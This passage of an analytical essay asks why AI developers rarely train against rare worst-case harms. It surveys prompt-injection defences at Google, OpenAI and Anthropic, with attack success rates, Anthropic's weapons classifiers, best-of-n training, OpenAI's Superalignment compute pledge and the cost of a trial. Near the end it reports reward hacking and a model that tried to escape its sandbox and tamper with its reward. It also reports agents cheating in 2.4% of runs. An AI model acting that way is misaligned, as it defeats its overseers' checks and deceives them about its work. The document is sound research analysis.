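Companies have applied adversarial training to agents that read email and browse the web. These agents face prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a page or message that the agent reads. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google trained Gemini 2.5 to resist these attacks. The team searched for attacks that succeeded, generated responses in which the model ignored the attack and continued the user's task, and trained the model on these examples. It also used reinforcement learning. The training loss is an average over the examples, but the search had already selected them because the model failed on them.

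The team then attacked Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 with three automated methods in two settings. The average success rate fell from 89% on Gemini 2.0 to 42% on Gemini 2.5. (The reported reduction of about 47% matches the difference in percentage points.) One method's success rate in a calendar setting fell from 98.6% to zero, while another's fell only from 100% to 94.6%.

Testing Gemini 2.5 only with old attacks would have hidden its weakness to new ones. Attacks designed against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. Newly designed attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 much more often, and attackers can keep searching for new ones after training ends.

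In the calendar setting, a warning in the prompt helped far more than adversarial training did, cutting the attack success rate from 94.6% to 6.2%. The same warning reduced the rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, which had no adversarial training. However, a warning not to reveal private information can also stop an agent from sharing it when the user wants it to.

Google made it a critical requirement that robustness training not unduly harm Gemini's usefulness. The team left the rest of the training regime unchanged, and the model's score on a public leaderboard matched those of other top models. This fits the competition explanation if Google adopts robust methods only when customers cannot see a loss in usefulness. But there is no sign that Google rejected a more robust version because it was less capable.

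OpenAI's method for training its browsing agent comes closest to training on the current worst cases. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes training the agent against OpenAI's best automated attacker and prioritizing attacks that still succeed. OpenAI had already released the resulting model to all Atlas users when it published the post. The post reports no success rates, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

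OpenAI adopted adversarial training while expecting that prompt injection would probably never be fully solved, and it calls robustness to such attacks "a hard, open problem". Companies evidently do not wait for a complete solution before changing how they train a model, so imperfection alone cannot explain why tail-risk objectives are rare. The technical explanation has to be that these objectives have so far offered too little benefit.

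Anthropic's figures help separate training from outside safeguards. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that early safeguards had cut the success rate of attacks on its browser agent from 23.6% to 11.2%. It later used reinforcement learning to reward Claude for recognising and ignoring injected instructions, and improved the classifiers that scan web content. Anthropic tested several models against an attacker that adapts its methods:

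| Model | Model alone | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The improved safeguards helped both models and made a much bigger difference than the change of model. Anthropic says the improvements informed its decision to offer the browser extension to more customers, so robustness had a direct commercial use.

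The newer Opus 5 did better still. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios were independent random trials, the true success rate could still be about 2%. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

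Competition is unusually favourable to this kind of robustness because customers themselves are harmed when an agent forwards their private documents to a thief. Few businesses would give an agent access to their email without some protection.

### Classifiers around the model

Anthropic's safety classifiers are a harder test of the competition explanation, because they burden customers mainly to protect other people. They are separate models that block conversations seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates that the first version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. That version also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations. At that rate, a service with ten million conversations a day would refuse about 38,000 more of them.

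*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that these two drawbacks made the system less viable to deploy. This is a rare published statement that the drawbacks of a working safety method held back its use. Anthropic responded by redesigning the system so that its classifiers judge an answer together with the request that led to it. A linear classifier that reads the model's internal activations and needs very little compute screens every conversation, then passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier.

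| System | Compute, relative to the last generation | Serious vulnerabilities found | Test queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier for requests and answers | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by a classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

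(The first row is a newer implementation of the original design, which refused far less often than the version from 2025.)

If the last generation still added about 24% to running costs, the final system would add less than 1%. The evidence that the final system is more robust is weaker. Testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 queries, compared with about four expected at the last generation's rate, but that difference could be luck. The combined results for the three newer systems are more convincing, with eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. However, the testers' questions and rewards changed between systems, and experts outside the main test programme found general ways around the two-classifier version.

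The probe's training contains something very close to a tail-risk objective. Its loss for one conversation is

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_t w_t\,\ell(y,\bar z_t),\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'}e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

where z̄_t is the probe's suspicion at position t, averaged over the last few tokens, y records whether the conversation is harmful, and ℓ is the usual classification loss. With τ = 1, the value Anthropic used, suspicion levels of −3, 0 and 3 at three positions would receive about 0.2%, 5% and 95% of the weight.

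Training gives the most weight to the position in a conversation that the probe rates most suspicious. In a harmless conversation, that position is the probe's worst false alarm. In a harmful one, it is where the probe does best, so the probe only has to detect the harm at some point. Cunningham and colleagues found that attacks succeeded most often when they removed both this weighting and the averaging over tokens. Tail-weighted training can therefore work inside a commercial system, at least for a small classifier with labelled data, although the tail it covers here is customers being wrongly blocked.

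### Rewarding the best samples

Companies also train on the opposite tail, the highest-reward answers. Meta's Llama 2 team sampled several answers to each prompt, kept the one with the highest reward and trained the model on it. Google's Gemma 3 team used an improved version of BOND, or best-of-n distillation, which trains a model so that a single answer resembles the best of n samples.

Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, give the probability of an answer y when the model π produces N answers and keeps the best:

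$$\pi_N(y)=N\,C(y)^{N-1}\,\pi(y)$$

C(y) is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than y. The connection with CVaR is easiest to see if Q(u) denotes the score at rank u, from 0 for the worst answer to 1 for the best:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of }N]=\int_0^1 N u^{N-1}Q(u)\,du,\qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{worst of }N]=\int_0^1 N(1-u)^{N-1}Q(u)\,du$$

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\int_0^\alpha \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,Q(u)\,du$$

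All three are weighted averages of the ranked scores, with different weights. Model A and Model B from the first section have the same mean score, but the best of two answers averages 7.32 for Model A and 8.80 for Model B, while the worst of two averages 6.68 for Model A and 5.20 for Model B. Model B therefore scores higher on an objective based on the best answers, even though it occasionally gives a disastrous one.

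Pass-at-k training is the clearest case of such an objective. It rewards the model if at least one of k attempts succeeds, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)^k when each attempt succeeds with probability p. Takakura and colleagues treat it as equivalent to optimising the model for use with best-of-n selection. They cite research proposals for pass-at-k training, but the reports on Llama 2 and Gemma 3 confirm only that those models were trained to imitate the best samples.

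Imitating the best samples is less risky. If Model B learned to answer like the best of two of its own attempts, its disaster rate would fall from 10% to 1%, because both attempts would have to be disasters. Selecting the best answers removes the worst ones, provided that the scorer recognises them. This gives developers another reason not to use CVaR for common failures. The method can still weaken other abilities. One version of Llama 2 became worse at writing rhymes, and the team recovered the lost abilities by adding the best samples from earlier rounds.

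Training on the worst answers is harder than the widespread use of these methods might suggest, even though the formulas are similar. Suppose that a model always scores 0 and then begins to score 1 in 1% of its answers. The expected best of two rises by 0.0199, while the expected worst of two rises by only 0.0001. An objective based on the best answers therefore rewards the first signs of progress much more than one based on the worst answers does. Greenberg and colleagues' agent had the same problem in the maze.

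The best-of-n objective is concave in the probabilities that the model gives to its answers, so a local maximum is also the overall maximum if we ignore the complications of the network's parameters. Takakura and colleagues use this property to prove that their algorithm converges to the best solution. The worst-of-n objective is convex in the same probabilities, so training can get stuck at a local maximum.

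Successes are also much easier to collect than rare harms, and usually easier to check. If a model solves a problem once in 20 attempts, a group of eight attempts contains a success about a third of the time. A one-in-a-million harm would almost never appear in a group that size. Training gradually widens this gap because it makes successes more common and harms rarer, which leaves fewer examples of harm to learn from.

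Best-of-n methods show that companies can handle objectives that weight samples unevenly, but not that they could train on rare harms. Work on prompt injection suggests that this would require a way to produce failures on demand and to recognize them. In that work, developers can search for attacks that succeed, and it is fairly clear whether an agent obeyed the attacker.

### Cost, effectiveness or business interest

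| Method | Measured benefit | Cost | Who gains most visibly | Closeness to a tail-risk objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold reward, Llama 2 | Threshold catches 55% of unsafe answers | A second reward model | Users, and Meta's reputation | Partial, since it stops offsetting only within an answer |
| Averaged reward models, Gemma 3 | Less dependence on one scorer's errors | Several models to train, one to run | Users | Weak |
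| Severity-weighted reward, GPT-5 | Fewer and milder unsafe answers | No loss of helpfulness found | Users who would have met a refusal | Partial, since training averages the reward |
| Adversarial training, Gemini 2.5 | Attack success down from 89% to 42% | No visible loss on a leaderboard | Users of agents | Close |
| Adversarial training, Atlas | No figures published | No figures published | Users of agents | Close |
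| Injection training and safeguards, Claude Opus 4.5 | Improved safeguards cut attack success from 8.0% to 1.4% | Scanning of all untrusted content | Users of agents | Close for the training, none for the scanning |
| Weapons classifiers, Anthropic | Eight serious vulnerabilities where the old rate implies 19 | High at first, now small | Potential victims of an attack | Aimed at the tail, but leaves the model's objective alone |
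| Best-of-n distillation, Gemma 3 | Part of a recipe that raised scores | Several samples per prompt | Users | Opposite tail |

A small loss of capability does not predict adoption very well. Nearly all of these methods caused little loss, but so did CVaR fine-tuning in small experiments, and no company has confirmed using it. A method's drawbacks clearly matter once it works, as the redesign of Anthropic's classifiers shows.

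Effectiveness also doesn't fully explain which methods companies adopt. Google released Gemini 2.5 even though one attack still succeeded 94.6% of the time, and OpenAI does not expect ever to solve prompt injection completely. But both companies had measured or observed failures in their own products and had some evidence that training reduced them. Nobody has published comparable evidence for CVaR on a large commercial model.

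Most of the methods in the table are consistent with a commercial motive, since nearly every one that changed a model's own training also gave customers a noticeable benefit. The weapons classifiers are the main exception. Anthropic accepted extra refusals and considerable computing costs to prevent harm that would fall mostly on third parties. A disaster would also have damaged Anthropic, so its motive was not purely altruistic, but the classifiers are still evidence against the view that competition rules out every costly protection.

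Business interest may partly be a proxy for technical feasibility. Customers notice failures that are fairly common and easy to recognise, and developers can collect, check and train against those same failures. The commercial and technical explanations therefore make the same prediction for most of the table. Companies also mostly publish the methods they ship and rarely describe the ones they reject, so the published methods are a biased sample.

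The most informative case would be a failure that developers can find and check, that harms only outsiders, and that training can fix only with a lasting loss of capability. The failure that the weapons classifiers address meets the first two conditions reasonably well, but Anthropic could add the classifiers without retraining Claude and later removed most of their cost.

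## Safety staffing, compute and the cost of a decisive trial

Tail-risk methods may be immature simply because nobody has paid to develop them. OpenAI's best-known alignment team was reportedly short of computing power, which supports this view. But a fair trial of a tail-risk objective on an 8-billion-parameter model would cost roughly $380,000, which a large developer or a public funder could easily afford.

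### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. The plan included automated searches for problematic behaviour, which is also the first step of adversarial training, but did not mention tail-risk objectives.

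OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports from half a dozen unnamed sources that the team never received anything close to 20%. It had to rely on the ordinary quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely rejected its requests for extra processors. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote when he left that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

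The pledge was vague enough to make a breach hard to prove. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it meant 20% each year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. The pledge also covered only a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's compute doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three. OpenAI had also promised the compute for work on the problem, not only for the team, and expected many teams to contribute. Kahn's sources described only what the Superalignment team received.

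Leike blamed commercial priorities, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". This is direct testimony for the competition explanation, though he was describing safety work in general. Internal politics probably mattered too. Most of Kahn's sources said that access to compute got worse after November 2023, when the team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, but one said the shortage had existed from the start. After Leike left, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that put more weight on testing current models than on theories about future ones. They may have refused some requests for compute because they expected little from the research.

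### Where Anthropic put its engineers

Anthropic moved six times as many people in 2026, but only temporarily and mostly to other kinds of work. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, starting in April. Some researchers also moved from pretraining and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

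A company with strong rivals can evidently redirect staff when its leaders see an urgent threat. This threat was partly to Anthropic itself, because attackers might steal its models, so the move is weaker evidence of how a company would respond to harms that fall on outsiders.

Anthropic's alignment work that spring concentrated on faulty training tasks. In February it had discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking, in which a model collects rewards without doing the assigned task. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. It later trained a model on 80 environments where it knew or suspected that cheating was possible. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its sandbox and was willing to tamper with its own reward.

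A tail-risk objective would probably not have helped with reward hacking. A successful hack earns a high reward, so it falls outside the low-reward tail that CVaR training tries to improve. Repairing the environment removes the incentive to cheat and should also make the model better at the real task. A safety team with ten more engineers could sensibly assign all of them to such repairs, whether or not the company had rivals.

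For the same reason, safety's share of all AI research would be a poor measure of work on tail-risk methods. That share depends on whether one counts RLHF, security engineering and routine testing as safety. Counting Anthropic's 150 engineers could raise it considerably without adding anyone who works on training objectives.

### Cheaper research labour

Research labour may be getting less scarce, at least for work on failures that are easy to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one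 GPU, and the search lasted up to 48 hours.

An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the human researchers in the study received $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day.

The agents tried to maximise

$$\Big(\prod_{b=1}^{k}\frac{s_b-s_b^{0}}{1-s_b^{0}}\Big)^{1/k}$$

where s_b is the trained model's score on safety benchmark b, s_b⁰ is the untrained model's score, and 1 is a perfect score. Each fraction is the share of the safety gap that a method closes. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the plain average is 63%, but this formula gives 43%. The agents therefore had a reason to improve the weakest benchmark, much as in worst-group training, although each benchmark score was still an average over prompts.

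The top method for each of the ten failures also improved a benchmark that the agents had never seen. On the seven failures for which people submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best idea from 28 experienced researchers. The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the highest of about 150 noisy scores. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human proposals closed 20% on average. But the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

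Agents like these could run experiments with CVaR cheaply, but this study's rules might have excluded a useful tail-risk method. The evaluator rejected any method that clearly lowered one of three capability scores, however much it improved safety. This rule could reject a trade-off like the one Sagawa and colleagues found with BERT, where average accuracy fell slightly and worst-group accuracy rose a lot. The competition explanation predicts that companies will refuse such trade-offs for fear of losing customers. The researchers had no customers to lose, but their rule has the same effect.

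The agents also mostly refined methods that were already popular. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used a single published technique. Cheaper labour could therefore bring more work on familiar methods without making tail-risk objectives more common. Anthropic adds that some failures may be too rare for any benchmark to exist. A tail-risk objective would be most useful for those failures.

### What the computing would cost

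The best existing training stage to copy is the online preference tuning of the smaller Apertus 1.5 model. Xu and colleagues ran it for 948 steps, each with 256 prompts and twelve scored answers per prompt. If the 3,072 answers in each step were pooled, the tail at alpha = 0.1 would contain 307 of them. That is more than twice the whole batch Chaudhary and colleagues used with GPT-2, so a moderate risk level would leave plenty of answers to learn from.

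This stage took less than 12 hours on 24 four-GPU nodes, or less than 1,152 GPU-hours. The charter stage took two hours on 32 four-GPU nodes, or 256 GPU-hours. It used written feedback instead of scores, so there was no tail of scores to select, but it gives an idea of how much compute a very short scored stage might need.

A basic trial would use three risk levels, such as 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and run each with three random seeds, plus three runs with the ordinary objective for comparison. The table uses the price of $2 per GPU-hour given in *Olmo 3*, although Apertus used a different chip. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives the GPU-hours for Olmo.

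| Stage to repeat | GPU-hours per run | Nine tail-risk runs | All twelve runs | Cost of twelve runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter stage, Apertus 1.5 8B | 256 | 2,304 | 3,072 | $6,000 |
| Online preference tuning, Apertus 1.5 8B | up to 1,152 | 10,368 | 13,824 | $28,000 |
| Online preference tuning, Apertus 1.5 70B | up to 6,912 | 62,208 | 82,944 | $166,000 |
| Reinforcement learning, Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 3,777 | 33,993 | 45,324 | $91,000 |
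| Reinforcement learning, Olmo 3 7B Think | 9,760 | 87,840 | 117,120 | $234,000 |
| Reinforcement learning, Olmo 3 32B Think | 95,900 | 863,100 | 1,150,800 | $2.3 million |

The figure in the last row may be too low. The Olmo team extended its best 32B run by 21 days on 224 GPUs, and that extension alone used about 113,000 GPU-hours.

Reasoning models are a poor place to start. Their answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and generating them took 68,500 of the 95,900 GPU-hours in the largest run. To train the 7B Think model on the same number of answers, but only those from the worst tenth, a developer would have to generate ten times as many, and one run would take about 54,000 GPU-hours instead of 9,760. Most of the models' rewards were also either 1 or 0, and CVaR works poorly with such rewards.

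A new objective also needs tuning. In Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, experiments and failed runs took about eleven GPU-hours for every GPU-hour of final training. At that rate, tuning would add the equivalent of eleven runs to the twelve in the trial. For the Apertus 8B preference stage, the trial and tuning together would take about 27,000 GPU-hours and cost about $54,000. That compute is 0.3% of the 8.34 million GPU-hours that AI2 used to develop and train Olmo 3.

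### What the computing bill leaves out

Computing costs less than people's time, because people have to define and recognise the severe harms. The next table uses the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers. The quantities in it are rough assumptions.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training and tuning | 23 runs of the Apertus 8B preference stage | $54,000 |
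| Severity ratings to train a scorer | 5,000 answers at ten minutes each | $125,000 |
| Checking suspected failures | 2,000 answers at ten minutes each | $50,000 |
| Running the trial | 1,000 hours of researchers' time | $150,000 |
| Total | | $379,000 |

The third row depends on how rare the harm is. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from p to p′, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

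$$n\approx 7.84\,\frac{p+p'}{(p-p')^2}$$

answers from each objective. For a fall from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000, n is about 470,000. Testing the three risk levels and the ordinary objective would take 1.9 million answers, fewer than the 2.9 million that the Apertus 8B model wrote during a single run of the stage. But if an automatic judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000, it would produce about 1,900 false alarms and fewer than 200 real failures. People would have to check them all.

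For one-in-a-million harms, each objective would need 47 million answers, and a training run would contain only about three failures to learn from. The trial could therefore test moderately rare harms, especially with prompts chosen to provoke them, but could provide little evidence about the rarest ones.

A trial with 8 billion parameters also would not settle what happens at frontier scale, but a good result would justify a trial with 70 billion, where the twelve runs would cost about $166,000 before tuning. The cost of a trial on a leading commercial model is unknown. Morrison and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs take 10% to 23% of research and development compute spending at three major AI companies. If so, a trial would mainly compete with other experiments for processors and need not delay a release.

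### Why a cheap trial may remain undone

Low spending on safety fits both explanations. A manager may refuse a safety team's request for processors because a product needs them, or because the proposed method seems unlikely to work.

The price of this trial is more informative than a general safety budget. The trial would cost $380,000, about 5% of the $7.5 million that OpenAI granted to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI argues that companies like itself are best placed to do alignment research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, but this trial would use an open model with 8 billion parameters and would not need much compute.

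Running the trial would not make a company's products less capable, because the company could test the objective without putting it in a product. Under mild rivalry, the hypothetical company in the discussion of competition would gain a net $100 million a year from an effective method. The expected gain from a trial would cover its cost within a year if the chance of finding such a method were above 0.4%. If the company still declined to run the trial, it would have to think success very unlikely.

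A company facing fierce competition would not adopt the method even if the trial succeeded, so the trial would be worth little to it. Competition can therefore discourage even cheap research, and a company's failure to run the trial does not rule out the competition explanation.

This explanation fits universities and public developers less well. The Apertus team has already run a suitable stage and has the code, the processors and a scoring model. If such teams don't run the trial, the more likely reasons are that they expect little from it or would get little credit for it. The published gains are for small models and common harms, which makes the expected value look low. Academics also usually gain more from proposing a new method than from carefully testing someone else's, and a finding of no difference is hard to publish.

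Companies may also have run such trials and kept the results private. Outside the companies, automated researchers could make the lack of credit for this work less of an obstacle, since agents don't need publications and 1,000 hours of their time would cost about $4,000. People would still have to supply the severity ratings, and they would have to check the agents' work because monitoring found cheating in 2.4% of runs.
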